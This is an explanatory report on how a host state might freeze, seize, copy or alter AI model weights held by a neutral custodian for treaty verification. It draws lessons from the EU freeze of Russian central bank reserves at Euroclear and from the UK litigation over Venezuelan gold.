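# Host-state seizure and legal inviolability of AI model weights held by a neutral custodian

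## What neutral custody of model weights is, and what a host state can do to it

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. An automated training process sets them, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a policy proposal, puts their count at hundreds of billions to trillions. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model, even without the consent of the people who trained it.

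Under neutral custody, a third party, the custodian, holds model weights for others and may release or use them only under agreed rules. The depositors are the states or companies that place weights with the custodian or have agreed rights over them. The host state is the state on whose territory the custodian keeps the weights. A custodian could be an international organisation, a foundation or a company, but it must keep its disks in a building with power and cooling, in a country with its own police, courts and intelligence services. No such depository is known to exist, so any judgement about one has to rest on proposals, similar cases and reasoning.

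### Why rivals might share a model

One candidate for deposit is a model that checks compliance with a treaty. Suppose two states agree to limit the AI systems they train. Each wants proof that the other complies, but neither will open its training records to the other's inspectors. A model could read the records inside a sealed facility and release only a verdict. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) list, as one option, a mutually trusted AI system that evaluates other models, but add that it requires favourable developments in the technology.

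Someone has to keep that checker. If one of the parties keeps it, that party can tune its verdicts, or study the model until it knows what the checker misses. Secrecy matters in verification. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes verifying rules on AI training by monitoring chips, notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency does not disclose all its methods for detecting nuclear activity, and suggests that AI inspectors could likewise build up a secret stock of tests. A state that held the checker could practice passing those tests as often as it liked.

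Rival states have relied on agreed instruments before. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) recounts that the Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of a set resolution. Two states rarely hand the checking to a third party, however. Uppsala University (2026) found in a dataset of agreements that bilateral treaties use inspectors from the parties themselves 95% of the time. Multilateral treaties use institutional inspectors 47.4% of the time, partly because hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate and partly because a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political. A neutral custodian would therefore be unusual in a two-power pact but fairly ordinary in a treaty with many parties. Even so, two states can send inspectors to each other, whereas a single shared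 model has to be stored somewhere.

There are two further reasons to deposit weights. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, mention that states might cede advanced AI development to a joint international project, whose weights would presumably belong to no single member. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that a state that places computing hardware on neutral ground stands to lose it by leaving the agreement, which makes its promise to stay more believable. Weights could serve as the same kind of pledge.

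### Where the published proposals keep the weights

Harack and colleagues give the fullest account of a neutral site, which they call a "neutral mutually verified data center." A third-party state or an international institution controls it. The state proving its compliance and the state checking that compliance both inspect the hardware and monitor the building. In normal operation, nothing goes in or out unless both agree.

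The weights stay at the neutral site only briefly. The state under inspection trains or runs its models at home and publishes cryptographic commitments, short fingerprints that fix what the data was without revealing it. When a check is due, the state brings the data to the neutral site. The site confirms that the data matches the fingerprints, runs the agreed tests, reports the result and verifiably deletes the data. Shavit's earlier design is similar and uses a jointly trusted cluster with no outside connection and no persistent storage.

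Other proposals keep the data even closer to its owner. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing control of such a cluster. The inspected side restricts the cluster's communications and supervises its use, and the inspecting side supplies and secures the chips. One option in the paper is to store sensitive training data and user prompts in the data owner's jurisdiction. In *If you can't trust then verify*, the operator copies its weights into a dedicated audit room inside its own data centre, and no outside party takes custody of them.

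Most of these designs avoid long-term custody. That works for a model with one owner, who can take it back after each check, but a shared checker has no single owner and needs a permanent place to be kept. The closest published design is a larger version of the neutral data centre. Harack and colleagues suggest that states could also develop or run models there, so that the files never leave the building.

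The proposals offer very little on the law of the host state. Harack and colleagues go furthest. They accept that a host can always seize the site by force and that every scheme must allow for this. Even if another power guards the building, as states guard their embassies, the host can restrict which equipment and staff reach it and can monitor the signals that come out. As practical remedies, they suggest that each party might reserve the right to wipe or destroy every device with memory, and that there could be several sites in different countries. They put the politics "beyond the scope" of their work, and their discussion of location names no treaty, court or statute that would bind the host. Shavit considers whether a trusted third party or both sides together might run the neutral cluster, but not which country it would be in. Wasil and colleagues survey ten verification methods, none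 of which involves custody of weights, and leave the powers of any international AI institution to future research.

### Five kinds of interference

A host state could take at least five separate actions against a model, and each would break a different promise to the depositors. The word "seizure" is too imprecise to distinguish them.

| What the host does | Promise it breaks | What a spare copy abroad achieves |
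|---|---|---|
| Copies the weights | Secrecy: nobody obtains the weights outside the agreed rules | Nothing |
| Blocks access to them | Availability: the depositors can use the model when the rules allow | Restores the service |
| Alters them | Integrity: the model that runs is the one the depositors agreed on | Allows a comparison that exposes the change |
| Orders the custodian to run or release them | Joint control: nobody uses the model without the agreed consent | Nothing |
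| Forbids their removal | Return: the depositors can withdraw or relocate the model | Makes the ban largely pointless |

Depositors would notice within the hour if the host cut the power, turned staff away at the door or banned the export of the disks, but the host can copy the weights without their knowing. To detect alteration, depositors can keep a fingerprint of the file at home and compare it with that of the file in custody, since a change to any of the numbers changes the fingerprint. But if the host has tampered with the machine that reports the fingerprint, the machine can report the old one, so the check needs hardware that the depositors trust. Undetected alteration is a serious worry for a model that checks treaty compliance, because an altered model might overlook one state's violations and work normally for everyone else.

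A host state can also order the custodian to run the model or hand over a copy, so it doesn't need to break in. The custodian's staff live under the host's law and may face penalties for refusing. If they hold the keys, locks and encryption meant for outsiders are of little use. The host could also combine several of these acts, for instance by quietly copying the weights and announcing a freeze a month later.

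### The legal terms

Freezing, seizure and confiscation are legal terms for different actions a state can take against an asset. A freeze (or immobilisation) forbids moving or using the asset but leaves its ownership unchanged. When a suspect's bank account is frozen, for example, the bank stops all payments from it, but the money still belongs to the suspect. In a seizure, the state takes physical or effective control of the asset, with or without a change of ownership, as when police take a laptop as evidence. Confiscation takes ownership permanently. For example, a state may keep a convicted smuggler's van.

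Immunity protects a person or body from a court's jurisdiction, or property from enforcement. For example, a local court cannot fine a foreign diplomat for speeding. Inviolability is the host state's duty not to enter, search or interfere with protected places or things, and to protect them from others. Police who chase a thief to an embassy must stop at the gate, and they must also hold back a crowd that tries to climb over it.

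These terms were developed for money, goods and buildings, and some fit weights better than others. A freeze corresponds to blocking access and forbidding removal. Seizing the servers lets the host do all five things in the table. Confiscation adds less than it would with a van, because legal title to a model matters little to a government that already has the file. Copying fits none of the three, since it immobilises nothing, leaves the custodian in possession and transfers no title. Inviolability comes closest to covering copying, because a host can hardly copy a protected file without searching or interfering with it. Immunity from the courts protects less, because an intelligence service may copy the file without going to court.

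### How weights differ from gold and bank reserves

Model weights held by a neutral custodian can be compared with the assets that states already keep abroad. A gold bar can be in only one vault at a time. Central bank reserves are mostly entries in another institution's books, and a host state can immobilise them by ordering that institution not to pay. The best-known recent cases are Russia's reserves after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine and the Venezuelan gold at the Bank of England. In both, the owner knew at once that it could not use the asset, and a later government or court could still release it.

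Copying a model's weights takes nothing away, so the depositors have no loss to notice, and the host does not undo the copying by returning the disks. A court that orders a bank to release gold can check that the gold has arrived, but nobody could confirm that a government had obeyed an order to delete every copy of a file. Shavit notes that the weights of models that break the rules can from then on be copied undetectably and run on consumer-grade chips.

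The copying is also quick. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, which a network link carrying 10 gigabits per second can move in about 13 minutes. At two bytes per parameter, the transfer takes about 27 minutes. Storage is cheap too. Baker and colleagues cite a price of $90 for a two-terabyte drive. *FlashBoot* (2026), an engineering paper on loading models, calculates that 217 gigabytes could cross a connection inside a server in about 1.2 seconds, although it finds that ordinary loading software takes far longer.

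The 13-minute figure assumes an open line, which a careful custodian would not allow. One defence is to cap the total data that can leave the building. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes get out, a thief cannot have taken more than that, whatever the method of attack. In this example, that would be 1% of the model. Such a cap suits a treaty checker unusually well because the checker's verdicts are short. With a cap of one megabyte a day, a thief would need a million days, or about 2,700 years, to get the whole terabyte out. The cap is a strong defence against hackers but a much weaker one against the host, whose agents can walk out with the drives or order the custodian to lift the cap.

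Encryption helps more, but mainly while the weights are stored. For data leaving a data centre, Harack and colleagues describe double encryption in which each party holds one key, so that neither can read the data alone, and they mention a variant in which neutral parties hold further keys. If a custodian stored weights this way and kept the keys abroad, a host that took the disks could not read them. But a model has to be decrypted to run, and it would run on chips in the host's territory. Some chips have security features meant to shield data even from the machine's operator, but their record so far is poor. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 across Intel's and AMD's versions. A host state can also give itself unlimited physical access to the chips, and according to Shavit the hardware security field generally accepts that someone with such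 access can undermine a chip's protections.

Keeping copies of the weights at several sites protects access to them but makes theft more likely. Harack and colleagues recommend several neutral sites so that no host can extract concessions by threatening a shutdown, and the advice is sound for that purpose. Suppose, for illustration, that each host has a 5% chance of acting against the custodian during the life of a treaty, independently of the others. With one site, the risk of losing access and the risk of theft are both 5%. With three sites, the chance that all three hosts block access falls to about 0.01%, while the chance that at least one of them copies the weights rises to about 14%. Encrypting the spare copies and holding the keys elsewhere reduces the risk of theft, as long as nobody has to run the model at the spare sites.

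Caps, keys and spares would all help against an outside thief. But a host government controls the site, the power supply and the legal position of the custodian's staff, and with enough time it could probably get past most of these protections.

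## The freezing of Russia's central bank reserves

A central bank keeps reserves of foreign currency, foreign bonds and gold so that it can pay for imports and steady its own currency in a crisis. Much of this is held in accounts abroad, where other governments can freeze it. Western governments froze about €290 billion of Russian funds after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, according to *The Euroclear Saga* (Balliauw, 2026). About €185 billion of this belonged to the Bank of Russia, the country's central bank, and was held at Euroclear, a financial company in Brussels.

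The freeze is the best recent example of how a host state, its allies and a custodian behave when a depositor becomes an enemy. The comparison with model weights is limited, because no treaty had promised Russia that these assets were inviolable and because money differs from weights in the ways already described.

### How the reserves came to Brussels

Euroclear is a central securities depository. It records who owns which bonds and shares, and when one client sells to another, it transfers the securities to the buyer and the money to the seller. In March 2024, its then chief executive told Balliauw that it held more than €38 trillion in securities. The Belgian government owns a minority stake.

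The Bank of Russia had securities at Euroclear in Belgium because it wanted euros, and large holders of euro bonds usually end up with securities there. It did not choose Belgium as a neutral location. US sanctions after the annexation of Crimea in 2014 had given it a reason to move out of dollars, and by the start of 2022 it held about a third of its reserves in euros and only about a tenth in dollars. This reduced its exposure to the US but increased its exposure to the EU, and in 2022 the US and the EU acted together. Balliauw finds it a mystery that Moscow did not bring most of the money home before invading Ukraine. He suspects that it expected a short war and a mild response.

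### A ban that left ownership alone

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU prohibited transactions related to managing the Bank of Russia's reserves and assets. The ban bound everyone under EU law, so Euroclear had to refuse if the Bank of Russia told it to sell a bond or send money to Moscow. This was strictly a freeze, since nobody entered a building or altered the ownership records.

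The ban was part of the EU's ordinary sanctions, which all 27 member states had to renew unanimously every six months (Kreilinger, 2025, *Article 122 TFEU*). Any one government could therefore in principle have ended the freeze by refusing to renew them.

### How bonds became cash, and cash became profit

A bond pays interest until it matures, then repays the loan. Normally Euroclear collects these payments and the client moves the money elsewhere. The ban stopped the money from leaving, so blocked interest payments and repaid loans accumulated on Euroclear's own balance sheet (Euroclear, 2025). By the end of June 2026 that balance sheet had reached €241 billion, of which €202 billion related to sanctioned Russian assets, according to Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026). The €202 billion covers private Russian clients as well as the central bank.

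Euroclear invests the cash and earns interest on it. InVenture (2026), citing Euroclear's figures, reports €821 million for 2022, €4.4 billion for 2023, €6.9 billion for 2024 and about €5 billion for 2025. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (2026) reports another €3.6 billion for the first nine months of 2026, which brings the total to nearly €21 billion.

The EU holds that this income does not belong to Russia. The Bank of Russia's claim on Euroclear for the money due to it remains intact, but the preamble to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) states that the cash balances that build up at the financial institutions "do not belong to the Central Bank of Russia" and are not sovereign assets. Similarly, a bank's customer is its creditor and does not own particular banknotes in its safe.

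On this basis the EU introduced a levy in May 2024. Balliauw reports that the interest would go to Ukraine, except that Euroclear could keep 0.3% for its costs and temporarily hold back 10% as a buffer against risks such as Russian lawsuits. The first payment, €1.55 billion, followed in July 2024, according to Euroclear (2024). The Kyiv Independent reports five payments totalling €8 billion by August 2026. Belgium also taxes the income and, according to Balliauw, has publicly committed the revenue to Ukraine. The Bank of Russia disputes all of this and includes lost profits in its claim for damages.

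### Belgium's objections to the reparations loan

The levy used only the income. In September 2025 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, proposed using the cash that earned it for a "reparations loan". In outline, the EU would borrow cash from Euroclear and lend it to Ukraine, which would repay only after Russia had paid reparations. The Bank of Russia would keep its claim on Euroclear, so supporters could argue that the loan was not a confiscation. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, backed a loan of €140 billion.

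The risk was that a peace deal or a court would end the freeze before Ukraine repaid, leaving Euroclear owing the Bank of Russia money it had already lent out. According to Balliauw, Belgium mainly feared a Russian claim of several hundred billion euros, which could effectively bankrupt the country if a court upheld it. Russia had a legal route for such a claim in the investment treaty that Belgium and Luxembourg signed with the Soviet Union in 1989. The treaty still binds Russia as successor and allows expropriation claims to go to independent arbitration. IISD's *1989 Investment Treaty Complicates EU Plans to Use Russian Assets* reports that the Belgian prime minister, Bart De Wever, called this risk a "Sword of Damocles".

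De Wever first set out his refusal bluntly at an EU summit in Copenhagen on 1 October 2025. He wanted every member state to sign an unlimited guarantee and the countries holding the other frozen Russian assets to share the burden. On 7 November Belgian negotiators walked out of a meeting after a Commission official accused them of protecting their tax revenue. Belgium's allies argued on moral grounds that Russia ought to pay for the damage it caused. Balliauw accepts that fairness matters, but adds that it would do little to help defend the decision in court.

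### The open-ended freeze of December 2025

The loan plan made the six-monthly renewals much riskier, because a single veto could now make the EU liable for money it had spent. On 12 December 2025 the Council, in which the member governments vote, adopted Regulation 2025/2600 under Article 122(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows measures "appropriate to the economic situation" by qualified majority. Kreilinger points out that this took away the veto of states such as Hungary and Slovakia. The European Parliament has no vote under this article.

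The Council had to justify the regulation on economic grounds because it relied on a rule about the economy. In the preamble, it argues that money returned to Russia would probably pay for sabotage, cyberattacks and a longer war, all of which would damage the EU's economy. Article 2 prohibits any direct or indirect transfer of the Bank of Russia's assets or reserves. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the assets will stay immobilised even if the EU ends its other sanctions on Russia.

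The preamble calls the ban temporary, but it has no end date. Kreilinger lists three conditions for lifting it:

- Russia must stop its war of aggression
- Russia must provide enough reparations for Ukraine's reconstruction not to burden the EU economy
- Russia's actions in the war must no longer pose a serious risk of severe difficulties to the economies of the EU and its members

Even then, the ban ends only if the Commission proposes it and a qualified majority agrees. The Commission's first annual review is due by 31 December 2026. The assets are in Brussels, but Belgium can no longer end the freeze alone by refusing to renew it. It would need the support of the Commission and most other governments.

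Belgium supported the regulation, but Kreilinger cites reports that it joined Italy, Bulgaria and Malta in a statement that the decision should not become a precedent for avoiding unanimity in foreign policy. Hungary's prime minister at the time, Viktor Orbán, called the step unlawful. Some academic lawyers also object. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the freeze is still mainly a foreign policy measure and that the Council used a power the treaties do not give it for that purpose. The General Court of the EU must now consider a similar complaint.

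### Why the EU borrowed €90 billion instead

EU leaders met on 18 December 2025 to decide on the loan. By Balliauw's account, the Commission suddenly accepted most of Belgium's amendments. The draft promised Belgium a "full and uncapped guarantee", but the word "uncapped" was still in brackets because the governments had not agreed on it. Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, said her parliament would never approve an unlimited guarantee. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, then sided with the opponents. French banks held about €18 billion of the frozen assets. Other leaders feared Russian retaliation against their companies in Russia.

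Within hours, the leaders agreed that the EU would borrow €90 billion and lend it to Ukraine, and that Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic would not have to contribute. Hungary later blocked the loan in a dispute over an oil pipeline. It dropped its veto on 23 April 2026, after Orbán lost an election.

The underlying assets remain untouched, but in August 2026 Euronews' *Four EU countries renew push to use Russian assets to support Ukraine* (2026) reported a new attempt to use them. Since September, some campaigners and Ukrainian officials have proposed moving the assets from Euroclear to another European custodian. Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, replied that transferring the assets without the matching debts would bankrupt the company, according to Mediafax's *„Încă nu există o soluție miraculoasă”*. The Kyiv Independent reported in October that EU officials ranked using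 the assets "at the bottom" of their options. A summit ended on 27 November 2026 with no deal on a further €45 billion loan for Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall* (2026). Leaders were to discuss the loan again in December.

### The lawsuits in Moscow, Brussels and Luxembourg

The Bank of Russia announced a suit against Euroclear in a Moscow court the day the Council adopted the regulation. It claimed about 18.2 trillion roubles, or about €195.6 billion according to The Insider's *Russia’s central bank files lawsuit in Luxembourg challenging the freezing of Russian assets*, which is roughly 21 times Euroclear's core capital of €9.2 billion. Euroclear reports that the court ruled for the Bank of Russia on 15 May 2026 and that a first appeal failed on 16 July. A further appeal failed in October, according to the Russian state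 media report *Жалобу Euroclear на взыскание 18,2 трлн рублей по иску Банка России отклонили* (Карпенко, 2026), so the award stands in Russia.

Euroclear does not recognise the Moscow court's jurisdiction. IISD notes that Regulation 2025/2600 bars EU states from recognising or enforcing any decision that Russia obtains in connection with the freeze. The award could therefore be collected only in Russia or in a third country whose courts accept it. *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reports that Euroclear sued in Belgium to block the award. The Belgian court appears not to have ruled as of late November 2026.

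The Bank of Russia has also asked a Brussels court to send a bailiff to Euroclear's headquarters to copy and preserve paper and electronic records from the summer of 2026, according to *МИД*, a report by the tabloid Life.ru. The bank wants to know whether Euroclear discussed changes to the sanctions rules with EU institutions. Whatever the outcome, the request shows one way an outsider could obtain a custodian's files without help from the host's government or intelligence services. An ordinary company has to answer such a court order, but an organisation with inviolable archives might not.

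Two further cases are pending at the General Court in Luxembourg. The Bank of Russia filed the first, against Regulation 2025/2600, on 27 February 2026. It is case T-150/26 (Global Sanctions, *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets*, 2026). In October the court allowed 12 member states, the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief to take part, according to the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ (*Суд ЕС расширил число сторон в деле о заморозке активов ЦБ России*, 2026). The second case, from September 2026, challenges a rule that lets courts in the EU forbid Russian parties to seek recognition of certain Russian judgments anywhere in the world (РАПСИ, *ЦБ РФ оспорил в суде ЕС механизм блокировки решений российских судов*, 2026). If the court annuls that rule, the Bank of Russia will find it easier to pursue Euroclear's property in third countries.

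### Does central bank immunity cover a government freeze?

Courts may not normally seize a foreign central bank's property to pay a creditor. The 2004 UN Convention on Jurisdictional Immunities of States and Their Property protects such property as a category separate from the assets a state uses for commerce. Too few states have ratified the convention for it to enter into force, but lawyers widely treat much of it as a statement of existing customary international law. Belgium's judicial code has given foreign central banks similar protection since 2008.

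None of this stopped the freeze, because the EU acted by regulation without going to court. Lawyers disagree about whether immunity covers such measures. On the narrow view, immunity protects a state only from the courts of other states. The convention refers to the jurisdiction of courts, which it defines as bodies that exercise judicial functions. Governments have also frozen central bank assets by executive order for decades, as the United States did with Iran's in 1979.

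On the broad view, immunity follows from the equality of states, so it binds every branch of a government. A rule that stopped judges from touching reserves but let ministers take them by decree would protect very little. The Bank of Russia relies on this reasoning before the EU court in Luxembourg. *Bank of Russia challenges regulation that blocks transfer of assets before EU court*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS, says the bank claims that the regulation violates sovereign immunity, property rights and access to justice, and that the Council needed unanimity to adopt it. For a temporary freeze, more state practice supports the narrow view than the broad one. Much less supports permanent confiscation by decree, which helps explain why the EU has been so careful to leave ownership unchanged.

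Even if immunity does apply, the EU can defend the freeze as a countermeasure, an act that would normally break international law but that a state may take to make another state stop its own violation. Under the conditions the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a countermeasure must be proportionate, aim at compliance and not punishment, and be reversible as far as possible. A freeze easily meets the last condition because the Council can lift it and release the money. Confiscation does not, and the reparations loan would have been a borderline case because Russia would have kept its claim on paper while Ukraine spent the money.

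The dispute is mainly over whether Belgium and the EU may take countermeasures against Russia for attacking Ukraine. Supporters of the freeze argue that the ban on aggression protects every state, so every state may respond to a serious breach. Critics reply that the International Law Commission deliberately left this question open, and that a general right to punish on behalf of others would mostly serve powerful states.

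The regulation's preamble describes the ban as "temporary, reversible and under periodic review", which is close to the language of countermeasures, but it never invokes that defence and relies instead on harm to the EU economy. That may be a problem for such a defence, because a countermeasure has to end once the other state complies, whereas the regulation's third condition could keep the assets frozen after Russia had stopped the war and paid. The General Court may decide the case on EU law alone, without answering the questions of international law.

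### What the freeze did to trust

Opponents of using the assets warned that other states would take their money elsewhere. The Kyiv Independent's *'No viable suggestions' on Russian assets yet, Belgium's Euroclear tells European Parliament* (2026) reports that Euroclear's managing director, Edwin De Pauw, told a European Parliament hearing on 19 November 2026 that market participants had "raised questions" about the rule of law and the protection of assets in Europe. Euroclear has an interest in saying so, but its own figures don't show clients leaving. Assets in its custody rose from more than €38 trillion in early 2024 to more than €45 trillion in mid-2026. Euroclear also reports that Fitch kept its credit rating at AA and called the legal and liquidity risks from the Russian assets remote over the next 12 to 18 months. The custody figures are weak evidence about governments, however, because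 most of the assets belong to private investors and rising market prices account for part of the growth.

The currency mix of official reserves changed little from the end of 2021 to the end of 2024, but central banks bought much more gold than before. According to the International Monetary Fund, the dollar's share of the world's currency reserves slipped from just under 59% to just under 58% over that period, while the euro's share stayed at around 20%. The World Gold Council, an industry body, estimates that central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold in each of the years 2022, 2023 and 2024, about twice the annual average of the previous decade.

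Some central banks have also moved gold home. India brought back about 100 tonnes from Britain in the year to March 2024. In the World Gold Council's 2025 survey, 59% of responding central banks stored at least some of their gold at home, up from 41% a year earlier. The Bank of England was still the most popular place to keep it.

The freeze probably explains some of the gold buying, which accelerated in 2022, but there were other reasons to buy, including high inflation and a prewar wish to depend less on the dollar. Poland, the largest reported buyer in 2024, is among the strongest supporters of using the Russian assets and is unlikely to have feared an EU freeze of its own reserves. The stable currency shares are also weak evidence of trust. The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan all took part in the freeze, so a central bank that feared the same treatment would gain little by switching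 from dollars to euros or yen. Gold in its own vault is one of the few reserves that foreign governments cannot block.

### What this means for a custodian of model weights

Belgium's reluctance as host helped keep the underlying assets from being used for the loan, but it did not prevent the freeze, and Belgium had agreed to both the original ban and the open-ended one. A depositor that chooses a host for its moderation should therefore also consider who can direct that host. For an EU member, this includes the other member states, which can act by majority if they find a suitable legal basis. Whether EU law would override a treaty between a member state and a custodian is a separate question.

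A host outside any bloc is not automatically safer. Switzerland is neutral and, as a non-member, had no vote on the EU's 2022 sanctions against Russia. It still adopted them within days, and it immobilised about 7 billion Swiss francs of the Bank of Russia's assets.

The December 2025 regulation also shows the risk of relying on a voting rule. Suppose a treaty let a host bloc block access to a model only by unanimous decision, and a depositor relied on a friendly member's veto. The other members might later describe the model as an economic or security emergency and use a procedure without a veto. The depositor would need protection in the treaty itself, because a bloc can change the legal basis for its own measures without asking the depositor.

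Euroclear, the custodian, obeyed EU law, and as a result a Russian court ordered it to pay more than it could afford. In the first nine months of 2026, the sanctions and Russian countermeasures directly cost it €233 million, including €162 million set aside for claims in Russian courts, according to The Kyiv Independent. Besides the central bank, the claimants include Russia's largest bank, Sberbank, which has won about $104.84 million. TASS's *Court postpones Euroclear appeal on $104.84 mln Sberbank ruling to January 11* (2026) reports that the next hearing in Euroclear's appeal is in January 2027.

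Euroclear has a way to recover some losses. In 2024 Russia's securities depository used $3 billion from accounts in Russia to compensate Russian investors whose assets the EU had frozen. In April 2025 Euroclear took an equivalent amount from frozen Russian accounts, with Belgium's permission, and compensated the clients who had lost money. The Kyiv Independent's *The EU loophole Russia is using to free its oligarchs from sanctions* describes the exchange as a way for sanctioned Russians to get their money out. The exchange worked because money is interchangeable. A custodian of weights could not make up for a stolen model in this way. It could reduce its exposure by keeping no money, property or staff in a depositor's territory, but each depositor would then have less leverage if the custodian broke the rules.

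With the levy, the EU left Russia's ownership intact but directed most of the profits to Ukraine. The profit from a model comes from running it, so a host state could similarly leave the depositors' title alone, order the custodian to keep the model running and decide who receives the results. A custody agreement that protects only ownership would not prevent this.

Weights might be given a legal protection that the reserves lacked. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles do not allow countermeasures that violate the inviolability of diplomatic or consular premises, archives and documents, and the Bank of Russia's accounts did not fall into any of these categories. If a treaty gave weights equivalent protection, a host could no longer justify a search as a countermeasure against a depositor's wrongdoing, though it could still cut off the power from outside.

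Commercial reputation would probably protect weights less than it protected the reserves. Belgium and Euroclear worried about Euroclear's other clients, whose securities are worth more than 200 times the frozen Russian assets. A weights depository might have only two or three depositors and earn its host almost nothing, so the host would have little business to lose by acting against one of them.

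## The Venezuelan gold at the Bank of England

Venezuela's central bank, the Banco Central de Venezuela (BCV), lost the use of about 31 tonnes of gold in the Bank of England's vaults in London, without a published ban like the one the EU used to block Russia's reserves. Two rival groups each claimed to be the BCV's board, and the Bank of England asked a court which of them to obey. Nobody disputed that the BCV owned the gold.

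Venezuela deposited the gold in 2008 as 2,492 bars, according to Últimas Noticias' *Alto funcionario británico vendrá por asunto del oro*. The main ruling in the case, the UK Supreme Court's *“Maduro Board” of the Central Bank of Venezuela v “Guaidó Board”* (2021), put its value at about $1.95 billion. The gold was still in London in late November 2026, when its market value was about $3.6 billion, as calculated in The Rio Times' *Venezuela Says UK Envoy to Visit on Gold* (2026).

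### Two boards for one central bank

In 2018, before Britain took sides, the Bank of England declined a request to withdraw part of the gold, citing rules against money laundering, according to bne IntelliNews' *Venezuela's Bank of England gold to be routed through US Treasury accounts* (2026). Central Banking's *Bank of England kept gold reserves from Venezuelan government, reports say* recounts that several news agencies reported US authorities had asked the Bank to withhold it, but the Bank would not comment. John Bolton, then the US national security adviser, later wrote in his memoir that the British foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, had been glad to help by freezing the gold. Bolton's account is hard to reconcile with a Foreign Office minister's answer to Parliament in January 2026 that there was "no record" of the department discussing the gold with US officials (reproduced in Parallel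 Parliament's *Venezuela*, 2026).

Nicolás Maduro claimed victory in Venezuela's presidential election of May 2018, which Britain considered deeply flawed. In January 2019 Juan Guaidó, the president of the National Assembly, declared himself interim president, saying Maduro had usurped the office. The British foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, announced on 4 February that Britain recognised Guaidó.

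Maduro had already appointed a president of the BCV. In July 2019 Guaidó appointed a rival board to manage the bank's assets abroad, and a week later Venezuela's top constitutional court, the Supreme Tribunal of Justice, declared that board void.

Deutsche Bank owed the BCV about $120 million from a gold swap and had received conflicting instructions about the payment. In May 2019 it became the first to turn to an English court, asking it to appoint receivers to hold the money. A year later Maduro's board sued the Bank of England for refusing its instructions. Within five days the Bank made a "stakeholder application", a procedure for someone who holds property that two rivals claim, and asked the court to choose between the boards. According to Parallel Parliament, the Treasury had told Parliament that repatriating gold was "ultimately a matter for the Bank of England". In practice the Bank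 left the decision to the judges, who relied on the Foreign Office for the most important part of the answer.

### The one voice rule

When the British government expressly states whom it recognises as a foreign head of state, British courts treat the statement as conclusive. Lawyers call this the one voice principle. In a 1939 case Lord Atkin gave the classic reason: "Our state cannot speak with two voices on such a matter".

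According to the UK Supreme Court, the rule exists because recognition is something the government itself does, so only the government can say authoritatively whether it has done it. The judge asks whether Britain has recognised a person as president, not whether that person governs the country or won the election. In an early case, which the city of Berne brought against the Bank of England in 1804 after the Swiss Revolution, the judge would not take notice of a foreign government that Britain had not recognised.

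Since 1980 Britain has normally recognised states rather than governments, so the courts have no official statement to follow on who governs a state. In a case about Somalia, reported in 1993, Mr Justice Hobhouse declined to guess the Foreign Office's view from its diplomatic dealings. He asked instead whether the claimant existed in fact as the government of the state, which depends largely on how much of the country it administers. Guaidó would probably have failed that test, since his own side accepted that Maduro had at least some effective control of Venezuela. But a minister described the recognition of Guaidó as a "case specific exception" to the 1980 policy, and once Britain had recognised him, control of the country no longer mattered in court.

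Britain meanwhile kept its ambassador in Caracas, accepted Maduro's ambassador in London, and refused diplomatic status to Guaidó's representative. A government can therefore have a working embassy in the host state and still be unable to instruct a custodian there.

### Five rulings in three years

Mr Justice Teare gave the first ruling in the High Court on 2 July 2020 and found for Guaidó's board on both points. The Foreign Office had confirmed Hunt's statement in a letter to the court, and the judge held that this settled who was president. He then held that he had to treat Guaidó's appointment of the board as valid under the act of state doctrine, which stops English courts from questioning the validity of certain official acts of a foreign state.

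The Court of Appeal reversed this on 5 October 2020 in *Maduro Board v Guaidó Board*. Lord Justice Males distinguished a president *de jure*, who is entitled to the office, from a president *de facto*, who exercises its powers. He read Hunt's statement as recognising Guaidó as president *de jure*. That left open whether Britain still recognised Maduro as president *de facto*, and its continued dealings with Maduro's ambassador suggested that it might. Males wanted the High Court to put further questions to the Foreign Office. He also held that an English court had to consider the Venezuelan judgments against Guaidó's appointments.

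On 20 December 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously allowed most of Guaidó's appeal. It found the government's statement clear enough to rule out any implied recognition of Maduro. According to the barristers' chambers Twenty Essex, Maduro therefore had no recognised status as president "for any purpose". The court also held that English judges could not examine whether Guaidó's appointments were lawful in Venezuela.

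Maduro's board could now win only if the Venezuelan judgments met the English conditions for recognising foreign judgments, as the law firm Linklaters explains in *Supreme Court upholds in part the appeal of the Guaidó Board*. Recognising a judgment is different from recognising a government. English courts regularly give effect to foreign divorces and debt rulings without approving of the government whose judges made them, although they can refuse if the procedure was unfair or the result would offend English public policy. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the High Court to decide whether the Venezuelan judgments could be recognised.

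In July 2022, Mrs Justice Cockerill ruled again in favour of Guaidó's board. According to JURIST's *UK High Court rules disputed Venezuela President Maduro cannot access gold*, her main reason was that the Venezuelan rulings were not judgments about property and so did not qualify for recognition. She added that recognising them would conflict with British government policy, and that the Venezuelan court had denied Guaidó's appointees a fair hearing. She held that the evidence was not cogent enough to find that the court was corrupt or under Maduro's control.

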